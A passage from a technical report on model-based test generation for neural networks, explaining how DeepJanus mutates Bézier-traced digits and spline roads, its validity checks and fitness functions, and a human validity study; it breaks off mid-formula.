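# Generating valid test inputs for neural networks from structured input models

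## Valid test inputs and input models

A test input generator is a program that creates new inputs for a piece of software to find ones it handles wrongly. In ordinary code, an unsuitable input is usually easy to detect. For example, a function that computes the square root of a positive number raises an error when given a negative one. A neural network normally has no such check. It accepts any array of numbers of the right size, so a network that classifies animal photographs will return the name of an animal for a photograph of a car. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, use these two cases to explain why a proper test is much harder to define for a neural network than for a traditional program.

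*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) formally describes how a trained network differs from a conventional software component. A conventional component implements a specification S: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ ∪ {e}, which takes n numbers and returns either m numbers or the error value e. Inputs for which e is the correct output are invalid, and the working part of the code handles the rest. A trained network is a function N: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, with no error value among its outputs. Developers could train a network to flag invalid inputs, but they rarely do, and even then its structure would not separate checking the input from computing the result. Largely the same neurons (the network's small computing units) are active for valid and invalid inputs.

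The missing check matters because meaningful inputs are rare. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of images 28 pixels wide and 28 high, with each pixel a grey level from 0 to 255. That allows 256⁷⁸⁴ different images, almost all of which look like static. A generator that alters an image step by step can easily produce meaningless images, and the network will still classify them as digits.

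### Validity, realism and label preservation

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if people who know the task recognise it as belonging to the task and can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Validity differs from realism, which is how closely an input resembles a real example, such as a digit somebody wrote or a photograph somebody took. It also differs from label preservation, which means that an altered input has the same correct label as the input it came from.

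Changes to a handwritten 5 can show the difference between validity, realism and label preservation. If a generator bends the upper stroke into a closed loop, the result may be a valid, realistic 9. The label has then changed, and a classifier that outputs "9" is correct even though the generator records a failure. If the generator instead turns the black background a blotchy grey, the image is still valid and people still read it as a 5, but it looks unlike anything in MNIST, where every background is black. If the generator twists the stroke until no digit remains, the image is invalid and has no correct label. *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) shows altered 5s that remain plainly readable, one that could pass for a 9, and one that resembles no digit.

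Generators depend on label preservation because a new image has no known correct label, which testers call the oracle problem. The usual workaround is to start with a labeled image, change it slightly, and assume the label still applies. This assumption can fail. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026), for example, discusses a technique that blends two pictures in equal parts. If one shows a cat and the other a truck, neither label is simply correct for the blend, so the paper treats its failure counts for such techniques as upper bounds.

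Researchers define validity differently. Dola and colleagues call an input valid if it belongs to the distribution from which the training data came, which a program can estimate without human judgement. People accept the grey-background 5, for example, but a program trained only on black backgrounds may well reject it. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, are stricter than the 2022 definition in another way. They asked people to judge label preservation and realism separately, and they regard a cartoon-like picture as "arguably not valid" even when its subject is recognisable. Automatic realism scores are not enough to determine validity. *TestifAI* (2026) shows two altered versions of one image that score equally on a common realism measure, but only one is identifiable. This report calls an input valid if people can recognise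 it, because a developer learns very little from a failure on an input that nobody can read.

Invalid tests also waste developers' time. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that inspects power grids with image-recognition software. To find out how well the software would work in Canadian winters, the company added artificial snow to photographs from South Korea. One of the resulting images was usable, but another was so white that even an expert could not have found a fault in the equipment, and a third had snowflakes scattered over it in a way that made no sense. Errors on the last two would lead developers to investigate problems that do not exist instead of working on inputs that the system will meet.

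Invalid tests can also inflate measures of test quality, such as neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates strongly. In an experiment by Dola and colleagues on a small digit classifier, 100 valid tests reached a coverage of 0.692. Adding 100 invalid tests raised it to 0.808, which a tester aiming for high coverage would have counted as progress.

### How a search finds failures

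Most of the generators in this report look for failures by evolutionary search, which needs some number to say how close an input is to causing one. For a classifier, that number usually comes from its confidence scores. The last layer of a digit classifier produces ten raw values, z₀ to z₉, one for each digit. A standard formula called softmax converts them into scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉))

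Every score is positive, the ten scores add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the digit with the highest score. The formula also explains why an animal classifier labels a car as an animal. Its scores must add up to 1 over the available labels, which don't include "none of these", so some animal always gets the highest score, and that score is sometimes high.

The search starts from a seed, say an image of a 5 that the classifier gets right. It makes copies and applies a mutation, a small change, to each. Then it computes the fitness of every copy. A simple fitness function for this case is

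f(x) = p₅(x) − (the highest score of any other digit for x)

which is positive while the classifier answers "5" and negative once it answers something else. If the seed has f = 0.95 and its mutated copies have 0.96, 0.90 and 0.71, the last is the nearest to a failure. Selection keeps the most promising candidates and discards the others, the survivors undergo mutation in their turn, and the cycle repeats until f drops below zero or the time runs out. The search needs no access to the inside of the network, only its outputs. Some generators do use the inside, and follow the network's gradients, which show how each input number affects the output.

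On its own, such a search tends to produce hundreds of slight variations on the same failure. The usual remedy is to keep an archive of the best inputs found so far and reward new candidates that differ from those in it. The search then has two fitness functions, one for nearness to failure and one for novelty, and no single ranking. Selection favours a candidate if no other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. DeepJanus, the generator that Riccio and Tonella presented in 2020, combines these techniques to find pairs of similar inputs on either side of the point where failure begins.

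This takes many runs of the system under test. Weissl and colleagues set one evolutionary generator to use a population of 100 candidates and 25 rounds, which allowed up to 2,700 classifier calls per finished test. For an image classifier, that took about two minutes. For a self-driving car, each evaluation may require a whole simulated drive.

However, f does not measure whether x is still a 5. Turning a 5 into a 9 lowers f just as surely as finding a real weakness in the classifier does, and for a good classifier it may be easier. The choice of what to mutate is mostly what keeps the search among valid inputs with the right label.

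### Three things to mutate

The most direct way to generate test inputs is to change the pixels of a seed image. DeepXplore, an early tool of this kind, places small patches of random pixels on an image, brightens or darkens the whole image, or alters random squares. DLFuzz adds noise that is as faint as possible. Both assume that their changes are too small to affect how a person would label the image. That assumption is often safe for very faint noise, and DLFuzz's images did well with human judges in the 2022 study. But limiting each step does not limit the total change, and DeepXplore's lighting changes turned some digits almost entirely white or black. Pixel changes also stay close to the seeds, so they leave much of the space of valid inputs unexplored. Riccio and Tonella add that cameras seldom produce such corruptions unless they malfunction, and consider these tools better suited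 to security testing, where an attacker chooses the pixels. In *XMutant*, Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish checking robustness to small disturbances from checking whether a system copes with new inputs.

A second family of test generators mutates the latent vector, the list of numbers from which a generative model produces an image. Generative models are trained to produce images like those in their training set. In a variational autoencoder, one half of the network compresses an image into a short latent vector, and the other half rebuilds the image from it. A generative adversarial network trains an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in stages. A test generator such as Sinvad changes one number in the latent vector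 and decodes the result into an image, which can be realistic yet quite different from anything in the original data.

This approach assumes that the training data and the generative model are good, and that a small change in the code makes a small change in meaning. The second assumption may not hold. Sinvad altered one image of a house number from a 5 into what human judges read as a 1, so the image was convincing but its label was wrong. Restricting the codes to a narrower range helps somewhat. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) found that mild to moderate restriction raised the share of failure-causing images that people accepted, though it used only two judges. It also found that tighter restriction risked making the tests less varied.

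The third choice, and the subject of this report, is an input model, a structured description from which a program renders the actual input. The model describes a 5 as a few curves, each shaped by control points, and a road as its centre line. The generator moves a control point, and a renderer draws the new digit or builds the new road in a simulator. Blotchy backgrounds cannot occur because the renderer cannot draw them. Chen and colleagues point out two further advantages. The description has far fewer numbers than the image, so a search can cover more of the possibilities, and the model's builders can state rules in terms of the task. For example, the rule that a road must not cross itself is easy to check on a centre line but very awkward on the pixels of a dashboard camera.

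These methods assume that a faithful model of the input is available. Riccio and Tonella could not find an effective one for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs covering a thousand categories, so they left their model-based generator out of that part of the comparison. Even a faithful model enforces only its own rules. If those rules require smooth strokes on a black background, an output that began as a 5 but now looks like a 9 still satisfies them. "Valid by construction" therefore means that an output meets the constraints the builders wrote down. Whether people would recognise the output, and what they would call it, must be checked separately.

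### Input models in software and vehicle engineering

Engineers used this approach to test conventional software before it was applied to neural networks. In model-based testing, they write an abstract description of what a program should accept or do, and derive concrete tests from it mechanically. Riccio and Tonella note the approach's resemblance to model-driven engineering, in which developers work on an abstract model and translate it into the finished product. Image classifiers are harder to test this way because the tester often starts with a finished picture and must first reconstruct a description of it. In other fields the description already exists, and the 2020 paper calls input models standard practice in safety-critical domains such as automotive and aerospace engineering.

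The standard ISO 21448 also gives car makers a reason to search for failures of this kind. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The cause is a limit in what the system can perceive. According to the standard, such causes are especially relevant to machine learning.

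Riccio and Tonella summarized the 2019 forerunner of the standard as requiring engineers to identify unsafe situations and demonstrate that they are "sufficiently implausible". That is a fair reason to ask whether a failure-causing road could exist, but the current edition sets a slightly different test. Its stated goal, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), is to argue that the residual risk from hazardous scenarios is "sufficiently low". Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity, so an unlikely situation can still be unacceptable if people would die in it. The current edition is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (June 2022). ISO is preparing a second edition and began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026.

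The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. The troublesome ones are the hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. One method the standard lists for finding them is to vary a scenario's parameters, systematically or at random, which is very close to mutating an input model. However, this method is not enough for the whole safety argument. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to reduce test driving on real roads and found none that could fully replace it. A generator may find a bend where a car leaves its lane, but traffic data is needed to estimate how often drivers meet such a bend.

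## Drawing digits as curves and roads as splines

Two input models, one for handwritten digits and one for roads, underlie most experiments with model-based generators. Riccio and Tonella built both for DeepJanus. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) reused them in a generator that spreads its tests over a map of input properties. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) still used the same curves and mutation size. Any weakness in the two models therefore carries over to many published results.

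### Tracing a digit

An MNIST image is a grid of pixel values, none of which corresponds to a stroke, so a generator needs a description of the strokes before it can bend them. Riccio and Tonella use a free program called Potrace to convert each image to Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG), a text format that describes shapes by their curves. Potrace's home page, *Transforming bitmaps into vector graphics*, mentions scanned logos and handwritten notes as typical inputs.

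Potrace works with two colours, so the first step is binarisation, which makes every pixel fully light or fully dark and discards the greys that soften the edges of MNIST strokes. As Selinger (2003) describes in *Potrace*, the program then follows the edges between light and dark pixels, keeping the stroke on its left, until it returns to its starting point and completes a closed path. It inverts the pixels inside the path and repeats the procedure until no stroke pixels remain. A plain 5 yields one path, while an 8 yields three, one for its outer border and one for each hole. Potrace can also remove specks by dropping paths that enclose only a few pixels.

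At this stage each path is a staircase, because it runs along the sides of pixels. Potrace replaces the staircase with a polygon. A straight line can replace a stretch of the path if it passes within half a pixel of every corner in that stretch, measured horizontally and vertically. Among the polygons that meet this condition, Potrace selects one with the fewest sides, breaking ties by how closely the sides follow the path. It then shifts the polygon's corners by up to half a pixel to improve the fit, identifies which ones should stay sharp, and rounds off the rest with Bézier curves.

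The result is the outline of the ink rather than the line the pen followed. A mutation therefore pushes one side of a stroke in or out, making the stroke thinner or thicker at that spot. Bending the whole stroke takes several mutations, on both sides.

Tracing is also inexact. Selinger points out that many different outlines could have produced the same bitmap, so the program can only return a plausible one. Selinger designed it for high resolutions and warns that no tracing method works well at very small scales, such as a 10-point screen font at 75 dots per inch, which is about ten pixels high. Selinger expects decent results from scanned handwriting even at moderate resolutions, but an MNIST image is only 28 pixels high, not far above the size of that font. The redrawn seed will usually differ a little from the original before any mutation, and a network that misread it at that stage would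 have failed because of the tracing. MNIST images do at least have a uniform black background, unlike the photographs of house numbers to which Riccio and Tonella later applied the same model.

### Moving one point of a digit

Four points define a cubic Bézier segment. The curve starts at z₀ and ends at z₃. The two inner control points, z₁ and z₂, pull the curve towards themselves, usually without touching it. The formula is

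z(t) = (1 − t)³z₀ + 3t(1 − t)²z₁ + 3t²(1 − t)z₂ + t³z₃

where t runs from 0 at the start of the segment to 1 at the end. The four multipliers are never negative and always add up to 1, so every point on the curve is a weighted average of the four defining points.

To mutate a digit, DeepJanus picks a start point, an end point or an inner control point at random and moves it. It draws the size of the displacement uniformly from a range the tester sets. Riccio and Tonella used 0.01 to 0.6 without giving a unit, but the points lie on the image's 28 by 28 grid, so the values are probably in pixels.

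Take a segment that forms the top of a loop, with z₀ = (10, 10), z₁ = (12, 6), z₂ = (16, 6) and z₃ = (18, 10), where the second coordinate counts pixels down from the top of the image. Halfway along, at t = ½, the multipliers are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The height of the curve there is

(10 + 3 × 6 + 3 × 6 + 10) / 8 = 7

Now move z₁ up by the maximum of 0.6 pixels, to (12, 5.4). The height becomes

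(10 + 3 × 5.4 + 3 × 6 + 10) / 8 = 6.775

The middle of the segment rises by 0.225 pixels, three eighths of the displacement. The largest shift is 0.27 pixels, a third of the way along, where the multiplier of z₁ peaks at 4/9. This is less than the half pixel by which the tracing may already have shifted the outline. Moving an end point by the same amount shifts that end of the curve by the full 0.6 pixels, because the curve passes through it. In an unbroken outline, the next segment starts at the same point and moves with it.

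Riccio and Tonella chose Bézier curves because they preserve the smoothness and curvature of handwriting under minor changes. Each segment is a cubic polynomial in t, so moving a control point slightly gives another cubic that is nearly the same, whereas changing single pixels can leave specks and jagged edges.

Two segments join smoothly only if the inner control points on either side line up with the shared end point, and moving one of these control points breaks the alignment. In the example, the outline turns by about three degrees at z₀, too little to notice at this resolution. Short segments can acquire visible corners, however. If z₁ were only one pixel from z₀, moving it 0.6 pixels sideways would turn the outline by 31 degrees.

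The generator converts the curves back to pixels with two open-source graphics libraries, LibRsvg and Cairo. They fill the inside of the outline with the stroke colour and leave everything outside it black. Grey appears only in pixels that the outline cuts through. No number in the model controls the background, so mutations cannot alter it, which rules out blotchy backgrounds. No number controls variations in the stroke's shade either, so the generator cannot produce some valid inputs, such as digits with faint or uneven ink that people write and could read.

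### Building a road from ten points

The test input for a self-driving car is a scenario made up of a road, a driving task (where to start, where to finish and which lane to keep) and an environment. Riccio and Tonella vary only the course of the road's centre line. The road is always flat asphalt with two lanes of fixed width, a yellow centre line and white edge lines. Grass surrounds it, the day is clear, and the car must keep to the right lane.

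A seed road has ten control points. The first has a fixed position, and the generator places each of the others at random, 25 metres from the one before. The straight segments between them total 225 metres, which a car covers in about half a minute at the 15 miles per hour used in these tests. The generator joins the points with a Catmull-Rom spline, a chain of cubic curves. Riccio and Tonella cite the 1974 paper that introduced it, Edwin Catmull and Raphael Rom's *A Class of Local Interpolating Splines*. The spline is useful here because it is interpolating, meaning that it passes through its control points, and local, meaning that moving one point changes only the nearby part of the road.

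"Interpolating" means that the curve passes through its control points. For evenly spaced points, such as those of a seed road, the stretch from P₁ to P₂ is

q(t) = ½ [2P₁ + (P₂ − P₀)t + (2P₀ − 5P₁ + 4P₂ − P₃)t² + (3P₁ − P₀ − 3P₂ + P₃)t³]

where P₀ and P₃ are the next points on either side. At t = 0 only the first term is left, and the curve is at P₁. At t = 1 the terms in P₀, P₁ and P₃ cancel, which leaves P₂. The direction of the curve at P₁ is that of the line from P₀ to P₂, and the stretch that arrives at P₁ has the same direction there. The joins are therefore smooth wherever the control points lie. This is an advantage over the digit model, in which a moved point can leave a corner.

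"Local" means that each control point affects only the curve near it. The formula for each stretch uses four points, so moving one point changes at most two stretches before it and two after it. The range for road mutations is 1 to 6, presumably in metres. Moving a control point by 6 metres shifts the middles of the two adjoining stretches by 9/16 of that, or about 3.4 metres, and the middles of the next two by 1/16, or about 0.4 metres, in the opposite direction. If a single polynomial ran through all ten points instead, moving one would alter the whole road.

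Locality is limited on such a short road because four 25-metre stretches cover about 100 metres, nearly half the chain. It still helps the search. If a car drifts towards the edge in one bend, a mutation elsewhere can leave that bend intact, and a mutation in the bend can make it slightly harder to drive without redesigning the rest of the road.

The generator then calculates closely spaced points along the spline, using a recursive method that Phillip Barry and Ronald Goldman published in 1988. It writes the points to a scenario file for BeamNG, a driving simulator with detailed vehicle physics. Zohdinasab and colleagues used a version they describe as a free research edition of a commercial game. BeamNG builds the road surface from the points, adds the surroundings and puts the car on the road. As the car drives, a simulated camera sends images to the network, which returns a steering angle.

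The network therefore receives a stream of images, not the spline or its control points. These images depend on the network's earlier steering, because a car that has drifted to the left has a different view of the road. A pixel-altering tool such as DLFuzz can only disturb one stored image at a time, so it cannot show whether a wrong steering angle would take the car out of its lane. With the road model, the tester can measure this. However, the realism of the images depends on the simulator, not on the spline.

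### What the generator checks

A mutation may produce a digit or road that breaks a rule, so the generator checks each mutant before running the network on it. The table combines the checks described by Riccio and Tonella with those described by Zohdinasab and colleagues.

| | Digits | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Moved points must stay within the 28 by 28 grid | The road must fit in a square of fixed size |
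| Shape | No check | The start and end must differ, and the road must not cross itself |
| Difference from parent | The rendered image must not be identical | The rendered road must not be identical |
| Readability or drivability | No check | No check |

The road rules mostly follow from the driving task. The start and end must differ because otherwise the car would already be at its destination. The road can't cross itself because that would create a junction, where "keep to the right lane" does not specify what to do. The square is the boundary of the simulator's map, according to Zohdinasab.

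The comparison with the parent is necessary because rendering can erase a small change to the description. If an inner control point of a digit moves by 0.01 pixels, the outline moves by less than 0.005 pixels. That changes the brightness of a border pixel by about one grey level out of 255, and rounding may remove the difference. The network would then receive the same image as before, so the generator would waste an evaluation and might store the same test twice.

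If a mutant fails any check, the generator applies the mutation again until a mutant passes. Checking whether a line crosses itself takes very little computation, whereas Zohdinasab and colleagues report that a simulated drive takes several minutes. "Valid by construction" therefore covers two mechanisms here. The representation guarantees a black background and a smooth road under any mutation. The generator enforces the bounding box and the ban on crossings by discarding mutants that violate them.

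### Sharp bends

None of the checks limits how sharply a road may turn. A smooth spline can still contain a bend too sharp for a real road, and two mutations are enough to produce one.

Suppose the control points lie on a straight line, 25 metres apart, and one of them moves sideways by h metres. At that point, the spline's first derivative is 25 metres along the road and its second derivative is 5h metres across it. The curvature is the second derivative divided by the square of the first, or 5h/625 = h/125, so the bend has a radius of 125/h metres. One mutation of 6 metres makes a bend with a radius of about 21 metres, and a second mutation of the same size and direction reduces the radius to about 10 metres.

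American highway guidelines recommend a minimum radius of 47 feet, or 14.3 metres, at 15 miles per hour. The first bend meets the guideline and the second breaks it, but both roads can pass every check in the table. Riccio and Tonella applied the guideline after the search to judge the finished tests. Of the 142 roads on which their better-trained car began to fail, 141 broke the guideline.

The generator could easily reject roads with bends that are too tight, just as it rejects roads that cross themselves. It already has a series of points along the road, and the circle through any three neighbouring points gives the radius of the bend there. A later version of DeepHyperion restricts the angle between successive segments when it creates seed roads, but it does not check this angle after mutation, so mutation can still turn a gentle road into one with impossibly tight bends.

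Omitting the limit is defensible because Riccio and Tonella wanted to find where a car begins to fail and then ask whether such roads are plausible. If the generator rejected every road below the 14.3-metre limit, a good car might produce no failures, and the tester would not learn how much margin it had. But someone who wants a list of faults to repair would need to filter the output first, because most of the roads in it would not exist in a properly designed road network.

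### Digits after many small moves

The 0.6-pixel limit applies to each mutation, and a digit can be mutated many times. Riccio and Tonella ran their search on digits for 4,000 generations. Ten moves of 0.6 pixels in the same direction shift an inner control point by 6 pixels and the middle of its segment by 2.25 pixels, which is about the width of an MNIST stroke, often only two or three pixels.

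Because the model describes outlines, a shift of that size can break a stroke by moving one side in far enough to reach the other, or move a side out and close the gap that distinguishes a 5 from a 6. The grid check misses both changes because all the points are still well inside the image, and the digit model has no rule like the one that a road must not cross itself. The moves also would not cancel out as purely random ones tend to, because the search favours shapes that are turning into another digit.

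As a partial remedy, Zohdinasab's thesis requires the Euclidean distance between a mutant and its original seed to be less than 2. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. The limit makes sense if pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, in which case four pixels changing from black to white would reach it, as would sixteen pixels changing by half. Because the generator measures distance from the seed rather than the last parent, small changes can no longer add up without limit.

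However, the distance does not depend on where the changes are. Slightly thickening a long stroke may reach the limit and still leave a clear 5. Filling three pixels gives a distance of only √3, or about 1.73, but may turn a tightly written 5 into a 6. A stricter limit would prevent more changes that alter the digit, but it would also rule out many harmless ones and keep the tests close to existing images.

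Riccio and Tonella, and later Zohdinasab and colleagues, chose their mutation ranges after a few preliminary runs of the search. The 0.6-pixel setting is a workable step size for the algorithm, but it is not based on any measurement of how much change a reader can tolerate.

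## DeepJanus and the search for inputs where failure begins

A search that rewards only failure tends to go past the point where failure begins. Once a classifier misclassifies a bent 5, bending it further usually doesn't correct the error, so the search can continue long after the image has stopped resembling a digit. Riccio and Tonella built DeepJanus to stay near the point where the output changes. It produces pairs of similar inputs, and each pair comes from a single seed. The system under test handles one input in the pair correctly and the other wrongly. Riccio and Tonella call the set of all such pairs the frontier of behaviours.

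Developers can judge a system by comparing its frontier, the inputs where it starts to fail, with its validity domain, the inputs it is supposed to handle. The system passes if it starts to fail only outside this domain. A frontier input inside the domain points to a fault that developers should fix. In the DeepJanus paper's illustration, the misread digits from the frontier of a poorly trained classifier are still plainly 5s. The frontier of a well-trained classifier contains a 5 that could pass for a 9 and a shape that resembles no digit.

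A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because a search finds only some of the frontier, and only among inputs that the input model can describe. If DeepJanus finds no valid road on which a car fails, that is some evidence about how the car handles flat two-lane roads on a clear day, but not about hills, junctions or rain.

### Why DeepJanus evolves pairs

Earlier model-based tools for testing driving software, such as AsFault (Alessio Gambi and colleagues, 2019), try to cause as many failures as possible, which favours extreme roads. If the car leaves its lane on a hairpin, the developer cannot tell whether it would also have failed on a gentler bend. If the tool also supplies a slightly different road on which the car stays in its lane, the developer knows roughly where the limit is, at least for that road.

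Riccio and Tonella also expect pairs to help keep the tests valid. They argue that an input close to one the system handles correctly is also close to the validity domain, whereas a search for single failures is more likely to end up far from it. This is true only if the correctly handled member is valid. A digit counts as correctly handled if the classifier still gives it the seed's label, but a classifier can keep labeling an image "5" after it has stopped being a 5. Neither of DeepJanus's two fitness functions measures how far a pair has moved from its seed, so both members can move far from it.

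### Measuring closeness to the frontier

DeepJanus scores each member of a pair with a function called eval, which is positive when the system behaves correctly and negative when it does not. For digits, eval is the margin f described earlier, between the seed's label and its closest rival. For roads, it is the smallest value of w/2 − d during the drive, where w is the lane's width and d is the car's distance from the lane's centre. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car whose greatest distance from the centre is 1.5 metres scores 0.5, and one that reaches 2.2 metres scores −0.2. DeepJanus measures d from the car's centre of mass, so about half the car is outside the lane when the score reaches zero.

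One fitness function, f₂, combines the two scores. For a pair x with members m₁ and m₂,

f₂(x) = eval(m₁) × eval(m₂) if this product is positive, and −1 otherwise

The search minimizes f₂. Suppose the classifier labels both members of a pair correctly, with scores of 0.30 and 0.05. Their product is 0.015, which is close to zero because the classifier nearly mislabels the second member. A mutation then lowers the second score to −0.02. The product becomes −0.006, so f₂ is −1 and the pair is on the frontier.

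Replacing negative products with −1 stops the search from moving past the frontier towards confident failures. Minimising the plain product would favour a pair with scores of 0.9 and −0.9, whose product is −0.81, over pairs with scores closer to zero. With the fixed value, all frontier pairs have the same f₂. The product also works for pairs in which both members are misclassified. If their scores are −0.30 and −0.05, f₂ is again 0.015, and it falls to −1 when a mutation makes the classifier correct on one of them.

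Because of the fixed value, f₂ no longer distinguishes a narrow failure from a confident one. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) measured how close generated images came to an even split of confidence between two labels. DeepJanus's images were farther from an even split than those from the researchers' own generator, Mimicry, which searches for such splits directly. Weißl and colleagues suggest that changes to an input model are too coarse for fine adjustment. f₂ may also contribute, since it does not reward evening out the scores once a pair has crossed the frontier.

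### Rewarding variety

The other fitness function, f₁, rewards pairs that differ from those already found:

f₁(x) = spars(x, A) − k × dist(m₁, m₂)

Here A is the archive of frontier pairs found so far, and spars, short for sparseness, is the distance from x to the nearest pair in it. The search maximises f₁, which favours pairs that are far from the archive and whose members are close together. Riccio and Tonella included sparseness because, without it, their preliminary searches got stuck and covered only a tiny part of the frontier.

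The distance between two digits is the Euclidean distance between their pixel values. For roads, DeepJanus uses a weighted Levenshtein distance. The ordinary Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. DeepJanus applies this idea to the sequence of points and angles along each road, so the order of the bends matters.

Either member of one pair could correspond to either member of another, so DeepJanus compares two pairs by matching their members both ways. It averages the two distances for each matching and uses the smaller average.

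The constant k sets how much the distance between a pair's members counts in f₁. Riccio and Tonella regard 1 as a safe value and suggest lowering it if the archive ends up with too few pairs. They used 0.1 for digits and 0.01 for roads. For a digit pair whose nearest neighbour in the archive is 5 units away, f₁ is 5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.95 if its members are 0.5 apart, and still 4.7 if they are 3 apart. With these settings, f₁ mostly rewards novelty, and the archive does more to keep the members of each pair similar.

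### From one generation to the next

DeepJanus starts with 100 pairs for digits or 12 for roads. It makes each pair by copying a seed twice and mutating one copy. Every seed must be an input the system handles correctly.

DeepJanus chooses which pairs to keep using NSGA-II, a popular algorithm for searches with several goals. One pair dominates another if it is better on one fitness function and no worse on the other. Suppose pair P has f₁ = 5 and f₂ = −1, pair Q has f₁ = 4 and f₂ = 0.2, and pair R has f₁ = 6 and f₂ = 0.4. P dominates Q because it is more novel and closer to the frontier. Neither P nor R dominates the other because R is more novel but P is on the frontier. NSGA-II therefore puts P and R in the top rank and Q in the next. Within a rank, it gives priority to pairs whose fitness values are unlike those of the others.

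In each generation, DeepJanus selects parents by comparing two pairs of inputs at a time and copying the better pair. It then mutates one member of each copy, requiring the mutant to pass the input model's checks and differ from the other member of its pair. After running the system on the new inputs, DeepJanus picks the next population from the parents and offspring together, so a good pair survives until better ones displace it. Chen and colleagues later set out to improve on the mutation's random choice of control point and direction.

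A pair can enter the archive only if it is on the frontier. If its distance from the nearest archived pair is above a threshold, which is 4 for digits and 35 for roads, DeepJanus adds it. If the distance is below the threshold, DeepJanus keeps whichever of the two pairs has members closer together. For example, a new digit pair 2.5 units from its nearest neighbour would replace that neighbour if its own members were 0.8 apart and the neighbour's were 1.1 apart.

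The archive is the final output and also serves as a memory during the search. Without it, a search for novelty can move back and forth between the same areas. The distance threshold determines how detailed the result is. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 4 is equivalent to sixteen pixels changing from black to white. A lower threshold would let in more pairs that look alike, so the number of pairs in the archive depends partly on this setting and is not a failure rate.

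The last mechanism, repopulation, helps when the search gets stuck. DeepJanus removes pairs that descend from a seed already represented in the archive and replaces them with new pairs from seeds that have not yet produced a frontier pair. Repopulation stops once every seed has produced one. The July 2020 preprint by Riccio and Tonella describes a different rule, in which DeepJanus replaces a random number of the most dominated pairs and continues with randomly chosen seeds once every seed has produced a frontier pair.

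A run on roads lasts 100 generations and creates 1,200 mutated pairs, each of which needs at least one new drive. At about half a minute per drive, that is roughly ten hours of simulated driving. Classifying an image takes much less time, so a run on images can last 4,000 generations and create 400,000 mutated pairs.

### A good and a poor version of each system

To test whether the frontier reflects a system's quality, Riccio and Tonella needed systems whose relative quality they already knew, so they trained two versions of a digit classifier and two of a lane-keeping network.

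Both digit classifiers had the same design and learned from the same 60,000 images. They differed only in the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the network makes at each step of training. The good version used a rate of 1 and reached 99.11% accuracy on the test images, while the poor version used a rate of 0.001 and reached 84.34%.

Both driving networks used NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design and learned to imitate the simulator's autopilot, which uses the known shape of the road to calculate the best steering angle. The good version's training data included 30 varied roads. The poor version learned from a single road in the shape of a sine wave, y = 10 sin(x/10), measured in metres. The road's radius is only 10 metres at the crests, so the poor version's training images showed many sharp bends, but they repeated the same bend.

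Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus ten times on each of the four networks, with new seeds each time. For the digits, all these runs started from images of the digit 5. They also ran it on every digit class to collect images for human judges. For each classifier, they chose 90 pairs, nine per digit, and took the misread image from each pair.

Twenty workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk judged these 180 images. Each worker saw nine images, plus one clean digit from a computer font to check that they were paying attention. For each image, workers chose a digit from 0 to 9 and rated their confidence from −2 to 2. An image counted as valid if the worker's answer matched the seed's label. For roads, Riccio and Tonella applied the 47-foot highway guideline to each road's sharpest bend instead of using judges.

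### Validity at the frontier

| Failing inputs from | Checked | Counted as valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good digit classifier | 90 | 69 | 76.7% |
| Poor digit classifier | 90 | 82 | 91.1% |
| Good driver | 142 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Poor driver | 229 | 56 | 24.5% |

In both tasks, the poor version failed on a larger share of valid inputs, and the differences were statistically significant (p = 0.014 for digits and far lower for roads). Riccio and Tonella conclude that a good system begins to fail only where inputs are invalid or nearly invalid. The road results fit this conclusion well, since the one valid road on which the good driving system failed met the guideline by only 0.37 feet (11 centimetres).

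The digits support a weaker claim. Workers read the intended digit in 69 of the 90 images that a classifier with 99% accuracy had misread, so most of its frontier failures were on readable digits. But this classifier tended to fail on digits that people also hesitated over. Workers' average confidence in the readable ones was 0.46, not far above "borderline", compared with 1.52 for the readable digits from the poor classifier.

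The 69 and 82 from the digit survey are closer to counts of label preservation than of validity. Workers could not answer "none of these", so they had to assign a digit even to an unreadable shape, which counted as valid if they happened to guess the expected one. A 5 that had turned into a clear 9 counted as invalid, although it meets Riccio and Tonella's 2022 definition of validity. Only one worker judged each image, so one careless or unusual reading could change its result.

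The experiment also shows how little the input model guarantees. All 371 roads in the table had passed every check in the generator, yet 314 of them broke the guideline. All 180 digits had smooth outlines on a black background, but workers misread 29 of them. These proportions describe the difficult cases that the search seeks out and a tester receives, not everything the generator can produce.

### What the highway guideline measures

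Calling a road invalid because it breaks the guideline is a stronger judgement than the guideline supports. The relevant formula, as given in TxDOT's *4.7 Horizontal Alignment*, a page of the Texas road-design manual, is

e + f = V² / (15R)

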